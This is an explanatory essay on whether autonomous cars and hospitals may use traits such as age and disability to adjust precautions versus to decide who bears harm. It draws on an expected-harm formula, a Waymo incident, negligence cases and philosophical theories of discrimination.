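# Using personal attributes to adjust care versus to rank the worth of lives

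## What is the difference between adjusting care and ranking lives?

Personal attributes are traits of a person, such as age, sex, disability and frailty, rather than things the person is doing. They can help predict danger. Young children run into roads without looking, and a blow that bruises a student can kill a pensioner. But people have also long used these traits as reasons to treat some lives as worth less than others. Anyone who designs a machine that can injure people, or runs a service that cannot save everybody, has to decide which uses of such traits are acceptable. Engineers of automated cars face this question unusually explicitly because they must write into software what a human driver does by instinct. A common answer is that traits may be used to justify extra caution but not to choose a victim.

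### Two scenes

Suppose an automated car's software correctly recognises that a pedestrian at the kerb is a child of six, a blind adult or a man of 80, and the car slows down, which it would not do for a sighted woman of 30. In a second case, the brakes have failed and the car will hit either the man of 80 or the woman of 30, who are both crossing the road. The software steers towards the man because he has fewer years left to live. It used his age to take more care around him in the first case and to choose him as the victim in the second.

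A hospital might have one free ventilator and two patients who will probably die without it, one aged 80 and one aged 30. If the older patient gets the ventilator, the staff will adjust her care for her age, perhaps by giving her a smaller dose of sedative and checking on her more often. They could also use her age to decide not to give her the ventilator.

Adjusting care means taking more or different precautions for someone, such as driving more slowly or lowering a dose, because a trait changes how likely they are to be harmed or how severe the harm would be. Ranking lives means giving the same harm more or less weight depending on who suffers it. A car ranks lives if it steers at an old man to spare a woman because she is expected to live longer, and so does a hospital that refuses an older patient for the same reason.

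Harm allocation is deciding who bears a harm or risk that someone must bear. Ranking lives is one way to do this, and tossing a coin is another. An unavoidable-harm situation, or dilemma, is one where every available action endangers someone. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a set of recommendations by a European Commission expert group, adds that in a dilemma the car's behaviour determines which person or group suffers the harm. Triage, the medical counterpart, is deciding which patients get treatment first, or at all, when there is not enough for everyone.

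The principle of equal moral worth underlies the whole dispute. It holds that no person's life matters more in itself than another's. Bonnefon and colleagues call a version of this principle dignity, meaning that every human being has an intrinsic worth that nobody may trade for other ends. Ranking lives conflicts with the principle on its face. It is less obvious whether adjusting care does, since the child at the kerb gets something that the woman of 30 does not.

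The first half of the street scene happened on 23 January 2026, when a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV during drop-off hours, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports the company's defence that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, whereas an attentive human driver would, according to Waymo's model, have hit the child at roughly 14.

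NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had used "appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the presence of young pedestrians. That includes how the car should have been driving before the child appeared, so good braking afterward does not settle the question. The regulator assumes that the likely presence of children affects how much caution was appropriate. The file contains no evidence that the car had to choose between this child and anyone else.

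### A formula with three places for a trait

A short formula helps to keep the two uses apart. For any action *a* open to the car or the hospital:

total expected harm of *a* = Σᵢ wᵢ × pᵢ × hᵢ

The sum includes every person *i* whom the action might affect. For each person, p is the chance that the action harms them, h is how severe the harm would be, and w is the weight the decision-maker gives to harm to that person. The best action by this measure is the one with the smallest total. Braking lowers p and h but doesn't change w, because w depends on the person rather than the manoeuvre.

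Engineers already build software of roughly this shape. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes recent motion planning as an effort to minimise risk, and finds that a car which balances the risks of all road users does most to reduce the total, at slightly higher risk to itself. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, published a working planner that multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm to be expected from it, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each road user. In ordinary driving it then trades risk against travel time and comfort. (It also has terms for spreading risk evenly and for avoiding the worst single harm, which the simple sum leaves out.)

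Childhood mainly affects p. Swedler, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads*, analysed American crash data from 2016 to 2020. Among injured pedestrians under ten, 43% had been in "dart-out" crashes, in which someone runs suddenly into the road, compared with 8% of those in their twenties. These shares do not give the chance that a particular child at the kerb will run, and children had lower pedestrian injury rates per head than adults. But designers can use the shares to decide what sort of movement to prepare for. An injured pedestrian under ten was also about half as likely to die as one in their twenties, which is evidence against the idea that children are simply more fragile, although the two groups tended to have different kinds of crash.

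Blindness works through p as well. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that visually impaired people may have trouble detecting electric cars, which are quiet.

Old age affects h. The AAA Foundation, an American road-safety research body, estimated that the average pedestrian's risk of severe injury reaches 25% at an impact speed of 23 miles per hour and 50% at 31. A 70-year-old hit by a car at 25 miles per hour faces about the same risk of severe injury or death as a 30-year-old hit at 35. Fragility is the usual term for how badly a given impact or illness is likely to hurt a person. *Gender and age differences in components of traffic-related pedestrian death rates* also strongly links older pedestrians' deaths to what happens after a car hits them, but it found that exposure to traffic rises from the age of 45 too, so fragility does not fully explain the deaths.

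No crash statistics bear on w. A designer has to choose it.

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate how the terms work. Suppose slowing down halves both the chance of a collision and its severity, removing three quarters of the expected harm. Suppose also that the total delay over 10,000 passes is as bad as 5 units of harm, and that every w is 1.

| Pedestrian at the kerb | Collisions per 10,000 passes at full speed | Severity (0 to 1) | Expected harm | Harm that slowing prevents |
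|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted woman of 30 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Child of six | 50 | 0.5 | 25 | 18.75 |
| Blind adult of 30 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Man of 80 | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 6.75 |

The car slows for the child, the blind adult and the old man, because the harm this prevents exceeds 5, but it does not slow for the sighted woman. This only adjusts care, because the people's traits change p and h but leave every w the same, so a given injury counts as equally bad whoever suffers it.

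A designer could also make the car slow for a child by giving children a greater weight. If the child is behind a railing, so that a collision is no more likely than with the woman of 30, a car with equal weights drives on without slowing. If children have a w of 2, the expected harm doubles to 10, slowing prevents 7.5 of it, and the car slows. A bystander who saw only a car braking for a child at an open kerb could not tell whether it gave children extra weight. To find out, they would have to hold the danger constant and see whether age still made a difference.

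At least one published design can include all three terms. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) compute expected harm from the probability of an outcome, the change of speed in the collision and a constant for how vulnerable that type of road user is. They then add a "valence", a weight on each person's claim to safety that may vary with criteria such as age group, gender or type of road user. The valence applies in ordinary driving as well as in dilemmas, and a high one makes the car brake or keep its distance.

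Evans and colleagues say that valences are meant to bring in considerations such as vulnerability, fairness and liability where the public could not accept a decision based on physical harm alone, and deny that they measure anyone's popularity. This defence only partly works. If a valence stands for vulnerability, the formula already has a place for it in p and h, and counting it again in w exaggerates the danger. If it stands for how much the public thinks a child's death matters compared with an adult's, it ranks lives, however good the motive. Liability is different because it concerns conduct. Geisslinger and colleagues also discount the risk of road users who create danger by breaking traffic rules, which a pedestrian of any age can do.

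It is harder to decide whether remaining years of life belong in h or in w. A person who dies at 30 usually loses more years than one who dies at 80, so someone could measure h in years lost, keep every w equal and still send the car towards the old man each time. The definitions here prevent this by fixing h as the severity of the injury or illness itself, so that all deaths count as equally severe and any extra weight for youth appears in w. People who think that losing fifty years is a greater harm than losing five will object that this definition assumes they are wrong. The definition doesn't refute their view, but it makes the extra weight explicit, so they have to argue for it.

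### Equal worth and identical treatment

Equal weights do not give everyone the same treatment, so calling the result equality may seem like a cheat. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin addressed a similar suspicion in *The DeFunis Case*, a February 1976 essay in The New York Review of Books on race and law-school admissions, where he distinguished two rights. A right to "equal treatment" is a right to an equal share of some opportunity, resource or burden, as when each citizen has one vote. A right to "treatment as an equal" is a right to the same respect and concern as anyone else, which may or may not require equal shares.

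Dworkin described a parent with one dose of a drug and two children who have the same disease. One child is dying and the other is merely uncomfortable. Flipping a coin to decide who gets the dose would give the children equal chances but would not show them equal concern. Dworkin concluded that the right to treatment as an equal is fundamental and that the right to equal treatment only derives from it.

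A reader, Michael Winger, objected that giving medicine to the child who needs it most is "merely rational" and has nothing to do with equality. Dworkin replied in The New York Review of Books that July that a parent who cared much more for one child could rationally give the drug to that child even if he needed it somewhat less, and that this would not be treating the two as equals. Rationality in Winger's sense means choosing the action with the smallest total in the formula. A parent can do that with any weights, including ones that favour one child, so equality is a separate requirement on the weights themselves.

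On this reading, the woman of 30 has no reason to complain when the car slows for a child but passes her at full speed, because it would have slowed for her too if she had been as likely as the child to step into the road. Bonnefon and colleagues make a similar argument about cyclists. They argue that giving cyclists more room corrects a difference in risk and doesn't mean their safety is valued more.

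In the essay, however, Dworkin accepts that a person whose interests get full and sympathetic attention may still bear a loss for the sake of a larger gain to the community. He used this point to defend an admissions policy that had put DeFunis, a white applicant, at a disadvantage. In the example of the sick children, the drug is scarce, and the child who needs it less goes without. If a trait such as age changes how much a child needs the drug, it helps decide who gets it, and nobody has to think one child is worth more than the other.

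### A position in two parts

The position to be tested is that traits may guide precaution but may not decide who bears the harm. The second part forbids a good deal more than unequal weights.

In the example of the car without brakes, suppose every w is still 1 and a collision is certain on either side, with a severity of 0.9 for the man of 80 and 0.5 for the woman of 30. The total is now smallest on the right, so the car hits the woman. No one has ranked her life below his, but she is injured because she is young and sturdy. The second part of the position rules out using these personal attributes against her just as firmly as it rules out hitting the man for being old. So does the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose ban for unavoidable accidents covers physical constitution as well as age and gender. In the hospital, a rule that gives the ventilator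 to whichever patient gains the better chance of survival also uses equal weights, but where age lowers that chance, age will sometimes decide who gets the ventilator.

Equal moral worth is an argument against unequal weights, but not obviously against using p and h when someone must come to harm. A defender of the full position needs a further reason to reject that use.

Designers can avoid the problem by keeping age out of the calculation. Geisslinger and colleagues estimate harm from mass, speed, the angle and area of impact, and whether a vehicle body protects the person. They deliberately exclude age, gender and quality of life. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) lists the pedestrian's age among the influences on injury but holds it fixed, partly to simplify the ethics. A car built on either model cannot use age to choose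 between the old man and the young woman when its brakes fail, but its estimate of harm also gives it no reason to pass him more slowly than her.

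## Why may precautions depend on age or disability?

A car that ignores age takes no extra care around a frail man of 80. That is a fault only if people who are easier to hurt have some claim to extra care. Defenders of this claim have appealed to equal concern for everyone's safety, the duties that come with power over vulnerable people, and a duty to adapt to disability.

### What the same delay buys

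The argument from equal concern is mostly arithmetic, which invented figures can illustrate. Suppose a car travelling at its normal speed hits 2 of every million adults it passes and 12 of every million children. If it slows down, it hits 1 adult and 4 children per million instead. Slowing adds three seconds to each pass, or about 833 hours over a million passes.

| Pedestrian | Collisions per million passes at normal speed | Collisions if the car slows | Collisions prevented | Hours of delay per collision prevented |
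|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 | 1 | 1 | 833 |
| Child | 12 | 4 | 8 | 104 |

If every collision is equally bad, whoever the car hits, and every hour of delay matters equally, then anyone who would accept 104 hours of delay to prevent a collision, but not 833, should want the car to slow for children and not for adults. Slowing for children prevents eight times as many collisions for the same delay. A car that slowed for neither would hit 8 more children per million passes to save time that its designers think is worth less than preventing those injuries.

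The adult has little reason to call this favouritism, because even when the car slows, the child's risk of a collision is 4 in a million, twice the adult's risk at full speed.

The case for slowing depends on how many collisions it prevents, which the number at full speed may not show. Suppose most of the 12 children run out so close to the bumper that a lower speed hardly helps, and slowing only reduces the total to 11.5. Slowing for children then prevents half a collision, while slowing for adults prevents one. A designer therefore needs evidence both that a group is in danger and that the precaution works for that group.

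The argument is also weakest here, because it favors the people whom care helps most, and they may not be the people in most danger. If some disabled pedestrians were like the children who run out at the last moment, with six times the adult's risk and little to gain from a slower car, the calculation would give them less care than the adult even with equal weights. A designer could look for a precaution that works for them, such as a wider berth or a full stop, or could guarantee everybody a minimum of care before any trait enters the calculation. But the calculation doesn't require that minimum, so the reason for it has to come from some idea of what each person can demand of those who endanger them.

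### Power over someone else's safety

In his 1985 book *Protecting the Vulnerable*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin began with duties that most people already accept, such as those of parents to children, doctors to patients and friends to one another. In each of these relationships, he argued, one person's interests depend heavily on what the other does. He thought this explained the duties better than the common view that people take them on voluntarily, since most people think they owe their parents something even though nobody chooses their parents. If dependence creates the duty, it should do so between strangers too, and the duty should be stronger the more one party's choices affect the other.

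A six-year-old pedestrian depends on a driver more than an adult pedestrian does, because she is worse at judging speed and getting out of the way.

Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, quote Goodin's remark that vulnerability "implies that the harm is not predetermined", meaning that someone must be able to prevent it or let it happen. If no driver could have avoided a collision, the child was unlucky but not vulnerable to the driver's choices in Goodin's sense. If the driver can help prevent the harm, the child has a claim on that driver, even if the same delay would do more good for somebody else. That claim sets a minimum of care, which adding up benefits does not provide.

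The obvious objection to adjusting precautions by age or disability is that everyone is vulnerable to a moving car. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a long dispute about who counts as vulnerable. Some writers treat vulnerability as a feature of particular groups, as did the Belmont Report, a 1978 American statement of principles for research on human subjects. Critics reply that such labels stigmatise the people they should protect, and overprotection can also do harm. Other writers treat vulnerability as part of being human. This view avoids the labels but gives a driver no reason to take more care around one person than another.

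In 2009 the bioethicist Florencia Luna argued that vulnerability comes in layers that circumstances can add or remove, rather than being a fixed label on a person. An 80-year-old who walks slowly isn't vulnerable to traffic in a pedestrian square, but he acquires a layer of vulnerability on a six-lane road where the green light lasts only long enough for a brisk walker. Ice adds another layer, and so does a quiet electric car if his hearing is poor. The city can remove the first layer by lengthening the green light, without changing anything about him. On this view, age justifies extra care only in combination with other factors, such as walking speed, the road and the timing of the signal.

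Luna's reply meets the objection, but it sets no clear limit on what counts as a layer. Mukherjee and colleagues apply the idea to people who drive partly automated cars. The car's body protects these drivers, so they fall outside the usual category of "vulnerable road user", but they have to supervise software that they cannot fully understand or control. This is a reasonable use of the concept, but nearly everyone on the road then has some layer of vulnerability, so vulnerability alone can't determine when a car should brake. Somebody still has to estimate how much each circumstance adds to the danger and how much a precaution would reduce it. Goodin's argument explains why a pedestrian has a claim to care, but the amount of care still depends on figures like those in the table.

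### Refusing to adapt as discrimination

Disability law is concerned first with exclusion rather than injury. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006, defines reasonable accommodation as "necessary and appropriate modification and adjustments" that allow a disabled person, in a particular case, to enjoy their rights on an equal basis with others without imposing "a disproportionate or undue burden". Denying it is discrimination under the convention. A shopkeeper who won't put out a portable ramp for a wheelchair user can therefore discriminate even though every customer faces the same step.

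Jacobus tenBroek, a blind American legal scholar who founded the National Federation of the Blind, had made much of the underlying argument forty years earlier. In *The Right to Live in the World*, tenBroek (1966) pointed out that a ban on turning disabled people away does little for a wheelchair user at the foot of a flight of stairs, who needs the building to be built differently. He treated access to streets and pavements as the basis for other rights, because people who cannot use them safely are under something close to house arrest, whatever rights they have on paper.

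Collision counts can miss this kind of harm completely. If a street is so dangerous that no blind person dares to use it, no blind person will be hit there, and a designer who looks only at collisions will conclude that blind people need no extra protection there. On the accommodation argument, the absence of blind pedestrians is a sign that something is wrong.

The convention lets a designer refuse a precaution only if it would impose a "disproportionate or undue burden". This wording still takes cost into account, so a sceptic can say with some justification that the legal argument restates the argument from equal concern. But the convention sets a higher threshold for refusal than a plain comparison of costs and benefits, which would let a designer refuse a precaution that costs only slightly more than the harm it prevents.

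It is unclear exactly which precautions are required. tenBroek discusses a Scottish case from 1920 in which the court thought that a city should guard the holes it opened in the street but need not pad its lampposts for blind people. He agreed about the lampposts, but for a different reason. He wrote that they are not very dangerous and that a blind man who walks into one needs little more than some extra "band-aids".

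The definition also fits traffic imperfectly. Accommodation concerns an individual's need in a particular case and often begins when someone asks for a change, but a stranger can't ask anything of a car that passes in a few seconds. The UN committee that monitors the convention distinguishes accommodation from accessibility, which is a duty to design for disabled people in advance. Ensuring that a car can recognise a white cane before it goes on sale falls under accessibility, while slowing for the particular person who carries one is closer to accommodation. Neither duty covers a child who has no disability, so the argument applies to age only by analogy.

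### A one-eyed mechanic and a blind telephonist

English judges reached similar results through the law of negligence, without discussing discrimination. Negligence is, roughly, a failure to take reasonable care. In tenBroek's summary of the American version, a court weighs the likelihood and severity of the harm against the importance of the conduct that creates the risk and the burden of preventing the harm. Likelihood and severity are the p and h in the formula for expected harm, and a person's traits can affect either.

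The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered the severity of a possible injury in *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950). Edward Paris worked in a London council's garage and was practically blind in his left eye from a wartime injury. In May 1947 he was taking apart the chassis of a vehicle for cleaning street drains when he hit a bolt with a steel hammer. A piece of metal flew into his right eye and destroyed its sight. The council had received a medical report on his disability the year before but had given him no goggles.

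Paris had only one good eye, and he went blind when a piece of metal hit it. A colleague with two good eyes was just as likely to be hit, but could still have seen after losing one. The Court of Appeal held that this difference did not affect the employer's duty, because it made the injury more serious but no more likely. The House of Lords rejected that distinction, holding that an employer owes a duty to each worker individually and must consider what an accident would do to that worker.

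The majority restored the trial judge's finding of negligence. Lord Simonds agreed that the gravity of the injury mattered but dissented from the result, because he thought the trial judge had neglected the ordinary risk that all mechanics ran. One witness had visited repair shops for 37 years without seeing a mechanic wear goggles for such work. Simonds's point is fair in principle, since even a terrible injury may not justify a precaution if it is unlikely enough, but wearing goggles is a small burden compared with total blindness.

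The severity of the harm in this case is better described by the condition the worker ends up in than by the loss of one eye. Paris and a two-eyed colleague would both have lost the use of one eye, so someone could object that the court gave the same injury more weight because of who suffered it. But the injury left Paris totally blind, which would be just as bad for anyone else, so the court could give his blindness more weight than the loss of one of two good eyes while still valuing both workers equally.

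The House of Lords decided *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1964) on likelihood instead. According to Quimbee's summary of the case for law students, Haley was a blind telephonist who sometimes walked about a hundred yards alone with a stick on his way to the bus. One morning the board's workers had dug a trench in the pavement, put up warning signs and laid a long tool handle across the way, eight or nine inches above the ground. Haley's stick missed the handle, and he tripped over it. The fall left him deaf. The guard would have been adequate for a sighted person, and the lower courts found for the board.

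The House of Lords asked whether the board should have expected a blind person to come along. TenBroek reports that there were 7,321 registered blind people in the London area and about 107,000 in Great Britain, or roughly one person in 500. Lord Reid added that "the blind people we meet must live somewhere", and that most of them had probably left home alone. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Denning had worried that barriers strong enough to keep blind people out of every trench would burden ordinary business too heavily. The House of Lords accepted that concern but found a less burdensome precaution, a light fence about two feet high, which the Post Office already used. The fence didn't have to hold a man's weight, provided he could detect it with his stick.

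tenBroek thought this ruling did too little. Few blind people carried canes at the time, he argued, and a fence designed for a cane left the others at risk. A later case in Leeds County Court went better for a man of that kind. Thompsons' *Highways vulnerable pedestrians and the code of practice*, a law firm's account of its own client's claim, describes a registered blind man who could get to his local shop without a stick. He tripped over the protruding feet of a street barrier and won.

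TenBroek's survey of American cases includes a contrasting ruling. In 1955 the Supreme Court of North Carolina considered the case of a blind man whose guide dog had correctly stopped at the edge of an unfinished repaving job. The man stepped forward and fell. The court held that the city had no duty to guard the drop in daylight, when it was "plainly visible". The city had treated every pedestrian the same way, which left blind pedestrians without any warning.

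Dorfman (2017), in *Negligence and Accommodation*, finds a consistent pattern in such law, despite exceptions like that one. Courts hold the person who causes an injury to a fixed standard of care, but they usually judge the injured person's own care in light of their actual abilities. Dorfman defends this difference on egalitarian grounds. The victim has life and limb at stake and the injurer only freedom of action, so the two relate as equals when the injurer accommodates the victim's differences. This explains Haley's claim better than the arithmetic alone, because it doesn't depend on blind people being easy to protect, although the burden of the precaution still limits what they can demand.

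The *Convention on Road Traffic*, an international treaty agreed in Vienna in 1968, now requires drivers to make the same adjustment. Article 7 says they must "show extra care" around the people whom traffic endangers most, which includes anyone walking or cycling, but above all children, people with disabilities and the elderly. Governments added this clause in one of the amendments that took effect in 1993 and 2006. Countries that join must make their own traffic rules conform in substance, and German drivers, for instance, must slow down for children and older people. The clause relies on the same labels that Luna distrusted, but it covers only how to drive near such people and gives no guidance on choosing between them in a crash.

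### Traits, behaviour and places

Age is a crude guide to who might stumble into the road, and the way a person walks may be a better one. In another invented example, 200 of 1,000 older pedestrians and 20 of 1,000 younger ones walk unsteadily. Whatever their age, unsteady walkers stumble into a car's path 30 times per million passes, and steady walkers 2 times. A car that slows for age alone slows for 800 steady older people, who are no more likely to stumble than steady younger people, and passes 20 unsteady younger people at full speed. A car that slows for an unsteady gait slows for all 220 unsteady walkers, whether the cause is drink, illness, injury or something else, and doesn't have to guess anyone's age from their face.

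The test is whether the trait still helps predict harm once the car has taken the person's behaviour into account. In this example, age doesn't improve the estimate of who will stumble, but it may considerably improve the estimate of how badly a collision would hurt them. An 80-year-old who walks steadily can still have fragile bones, just as no one could tell from the way Paris swung his hammer that he had only one good eye.

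Behaviour can also come too late. A child standing still at the kerb hasn't done anything yet, and by the time she runs, the car may be too close to stop. Her age is useful because it is visible earlier. But age isn't always visible in time either. The child whom the Waymo taxi hit in Santa Monica came out from behind a parked SUV, so the best early clues were the school and the time of day. Precautions based on places, like slower driving near schools or a two-foot fence around a trench, also work without anyone having to be identified. With such a fence, the London Electricity Board could have protected Haley without knowing that he existed.

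When a precaution depends on disability, it usually depends on a narrower trait than being disabled. tenBroek noted that a large, level plaza without kerbs suits wheelchair users but deprives blind people of landmarks. Some people also signal what they need. By 1966, nineteen American states had laws that gave blind pedestrians special rights in traffic if they carried a white cane or used a guide dog, while preserving the existing rights of those who had neither. A car could sensibly follow the same model. It can take more care when it detects a cane, but it shouldn't take less than ordinary care when it detects none.

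Behaviour is not automatically a neutral substitute for traits either. Moura (2022), in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, a brief for an American disability-rights organisation, describes a test in which a researcher showed a computer model images of a friend who pushes herself backwards in her wheelchair with her feet. The model failed to recognise her as a person and indicated that the car should drive on, which would have hit her. This single anecdote doesn't show how often such failures happen, but a model that has learned only how most people move may misread the pedestrians who most need the car to slow down.

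Moura recommends training and testing such systems on a much wider range of disabled people, but warns that collecting data about disabilities can expose people to surveillance and discrimination. Developers can reduce this risk by collecting only the data the precaution requires. A car has to recognise a person in a wheelchair and detect that she is moving backwards, but it does not need her diagnosis.

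## What would make ranking lives by such traits wrongful discrimination?

If a car steers at an old man because he is old, the obvious complaint is that it discriminates against him. Philosophers disagree about what makes discrimination wrong. Several of the leading accounts rule out ranking lives only if certain facts hold, and one of them gives a reason to rank them.

Sangiuliano's *Discrimination* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2026) begins with a morally neutral definition, under which an act discriminates against someone if it puts them at a disadvantage because of a trait they have. Whether the act also wrongs them is a separate question.

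Two of the cases are familiar. In the first, a car slows for a child of six at the kerb but not for a woman of 30. In the second, a car without working brakes steers at a man of 80, who has 8 years left to live, to spare a woman of 30, who has 50. In a third case, a hospital has one free ventilator and two patients with pneumonia, who are equally likely to survive on the ventilator. One has used a wheelchair since a spinal injury ten years ago. The hospital gives the ventilator to the other patient because its scoring system counts a year of life with a lasting disability as less than a full year.

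All these acts fit the neutral definition. Even the woman at the kerb is disadvantaged, since the car passes her faster because she is an adult. Some philosophers would exclude her case by reserving the word "discrimination" for the treatment of groups that have historically fared badly. But a narrower definition would not explain why hitting the 80-year-old man was wrong.

### False beliefs about worth

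The legal scholar Larry Alexander (1992), in *What Makes Wrongful Discrimination Wrong*, thought that most wrongful discrimination is wrong because of its consequences. He made an exception for biases that rest on judging some people to have less moral worth than others. He argued that these are wrong however small their effects, "because they reflect incorrect moral judgments".

On this view, designers may make a vehicle slow for a child because children run into roads, but it is wrong to make it slow in the same way because they think a child is worth more than an adult. Lippert-Rasmussen, a Danish philosopher who criticised the view in a 2006 article on private discrimination, points out that it makes a false judgement in a group's favour as objectionable as one against it.

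The other verdicts also depend on what people believed. Designers commit the wrong that Alexander described if they think an old man matters less than a young woman, but not if they think the two matter equally and only want to save as many years of life as possible. The hospital can defend itself similarly by saying that the patient in the wheelchair is worth as much as anyone but will gain less from surviving. Alexander could still object to the consequences of such rules.

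Lippert-Rasmussen's counterexample compares two people who treat someone equally badly, only one of whom has a false belief about the victim's worth. In a version with cars, one engineer might make them hit old people because he honestly but wrongly thinks that the old matter less, while a colleague does the same knowing that they matter just as much. If there is any moral difference, the colleague has acted worse, so a false belief can't be what makes the act wrong. A defender might reply that the fault is holding such a belief irrationally, against plain evidence, but that doesn't explain why the colleague's act is wrong, since the colleague's belief is true. Sangiuliano reports that Alexander himself had abandoned the view by 2015.

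### Interests that count for less

Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) focuses on how people deliberate rather than what they believe. As Sangiuliano summarises the book, respecting people as equals means trying to find out their interests and giving them the same weight as anyone else's, unless there is a good reason not to. Both engineers fail to do this. The one who knows better also shows contempt, which on Eidelson's view makes the disrespect worse.

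In the formula for expected harm, this is close to a rule that every w must be equal. A car can slow for a child without breaking the rule, because the child's trait changes only p. The hospital probably breaks it. If it assigned a lower value to a year of life in a wheelchair without asking anyone who uses one, it never tried to find out what the patient's interests were.

The brakeless car is harder to judge. If its software gives the old man's injuries half the weight of the young woman's, it clearly discounts his interests. But a designer could claim to give equal weight to equal interests, and argue that a man with 8 years left has a smaller interest in surviving than a woman with 50. Steering at him is then disrespectful only if both have the same interest in staying alive, which we can't determine from the idea of respect.

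Accounts that depend on someone's state of mind also face an objection derived from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Arneson (2006), in *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?*, explains it with the example of a man who gives his wife what he thinks is poison but is actually the medicine she needs, and it saves her life. He meant to murder her, yet giving her the medicine was the right thing to do, so motives seem relevant to judging the person but not to whether the act was permissible.

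Suppose, then, that it is acceptable to send the brakeless car either way, and to decide by tossing a coin. An engineer who despises old people sends it at the man, as a coin toss could have done. On Thomson's view, we can blame the engineer but cannot say that the car should have gone the other way.

Arneson replies that we can also judge an act together with its motive, and that the combination may be wrong even when the act alone is not. On his account, discrimination is wrong when it comes from unwarranted hostility or prejudice. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who mostly shares Thomson's view of motives, also makes an exception for discrimination. Employers have wide discretion to dismiss people, but they may not dismiss someone because she is a woman. The exception fits the brakeless car case, since a bad reason can make the most difference when either choice would otherwise be allowed.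 I would not treat the matter as closed, however, because *No Disrespect*, an article critical of such accounts, argues that the engineer's bad character explains our reaction just as well.

### What a rule expresses

In her 2008 book *When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argued that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans them, regardless of what the discriminator thinks or what effects follow. On her account, an act demeans people if it marks them as less than equal, given their society's history and conventions, and if whoever does it has power over them. An employer who fires a woman for her sex demeans her, whereas firing her for the number of syllables in her surname would be absurd but would not mark her as less than equal.

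A car that slows for a child demeans nobody in a society where adults expect to look out for children. The ventilator rule demeans the patient in the wheelchair, at least where institutions have a record of treating disabled people's lives as hardly worth living. The case of steering at the old man is less clear. It demeans him where people commonly talk about the old as a burden, but it might not where most people, including the old, think it fair to rescue the young first, especially since nearly everyone hopes to be old one day. The same steering program could therefore be wrongful discrimination in one country and acceptable in another.

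Protective acts can also have a demeaning social meaning. Keeping women out of a dangerous job may make them safer, but it treats them as unable to decide for themselves. A car that stopped and announced over a loudspeaker that it was waiting for a disabled person would reduce the danger to that person but still demean them. So Hellman's test doesn't fully match the distinction between care and harm allocation.

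Sangiuliano tests the account with the example of a tourist who utters a slur without knowing its local meaning. If the word hurts nobody and the tourist wasn't careless, it is hard to see why its conventional meaning should make saying it wrong. If it does hurt someone, the hurt explains why saying it was wrong. Andrea Sangiovanni, a philosopher at King's College London, replies that a demeaning act can itself harm the victim by denying them recognition as someone whose identity has value, even if no further loss follows.

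This reply is less convincing for a rule inside a car's software, because the man the car hits may never learn why it hit him rather than someone else. *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?* treats this as a reason to adopt Hellman's account, on which an act can demean people who don't notice it. That account lets us object to secret rules, but it is odd to say that a rule sends a message nobody can read. It seems more natural to say that the rule would demean old people if they found out about it.

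### Harm, and people who have had less life

Lippert-Rasmussen thinks discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does. He measures harm using Arneson's principle that a benefit matters more the larger it is, the less lifetime well-being the person could expect without it, and the more they deserve it. Giving extra weight to the worse off is called prioritarianism, and it explains why discrimination against a badly-off group is usually worse than against a privileged one.

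It also favours the young. Lippert-Rasmussen doesn't say how much extra weight the worse off should get, so the following measure is invented. Assume both pedestrians are equally deserving and every year of life is equally good.

value of a rescue = 100 × years gained ÷ age at death without the rescue

Saving the 30-year-old woman is worth 100 × 50 ÷ 30, or about 167. Saving the 80-year-old man is worth 100 × 8 ÷ 80, or 10. Even if she had only 8 years left, saving her would be worth about 27, because she has lived far fewer years. Other things being equal, the car should therefore steer at him. The "fair innings" argument, that everyone should have the chance of a normal lifespan, leads to a similar result.

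The same weights apply in ordinary driving. A six-year-old has had less life than either pedestrian, so she gets extra weight in addition to any she gets for being in more danger. A car that followed the principle might slow for a child behind a railing but not for an equally safe adult. It would rank lives in both settings, which is consistent but contrary to the asymmetry.

Under the principle, the lower the hospital rates the life of the patient in the wheelchair, the less she gains by surviving, but the stronger her claim to priority as someone worse off. If her life is in fact as good as anyone else's, the hospital has no reason to rate it lower.

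But other things are seldom equal. Lippert-Rasmussen stresses that discrimination by a trait such as race or age harms more people than its direct victims. Stigma spreads to others who share the trait, and many small acts add up. Suppose a country has 10 million people aged about 80, and a choice like this one arises on its roads ten times a year. On the invented measure, steering at the old does more harm than good if knowing about the rule deprives each of these 10 million people, every year, of more well-being than 66 minutes of life contain. Worry about crossing the road could easily do that. But the calculation counts this added harm only for people who know the rule, so a manufacturer could improve the result by keeping the rule secret.

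The usual counterexample to the harm-based account also depends on secrecy. An employer fires a woman because he dislikes women, but he convincingly gives another reason. She soon finds a better job. He seems to have wronged her, although she is better off. A defender of the account can reply that the employer has a bad character but that his act was not wrong.

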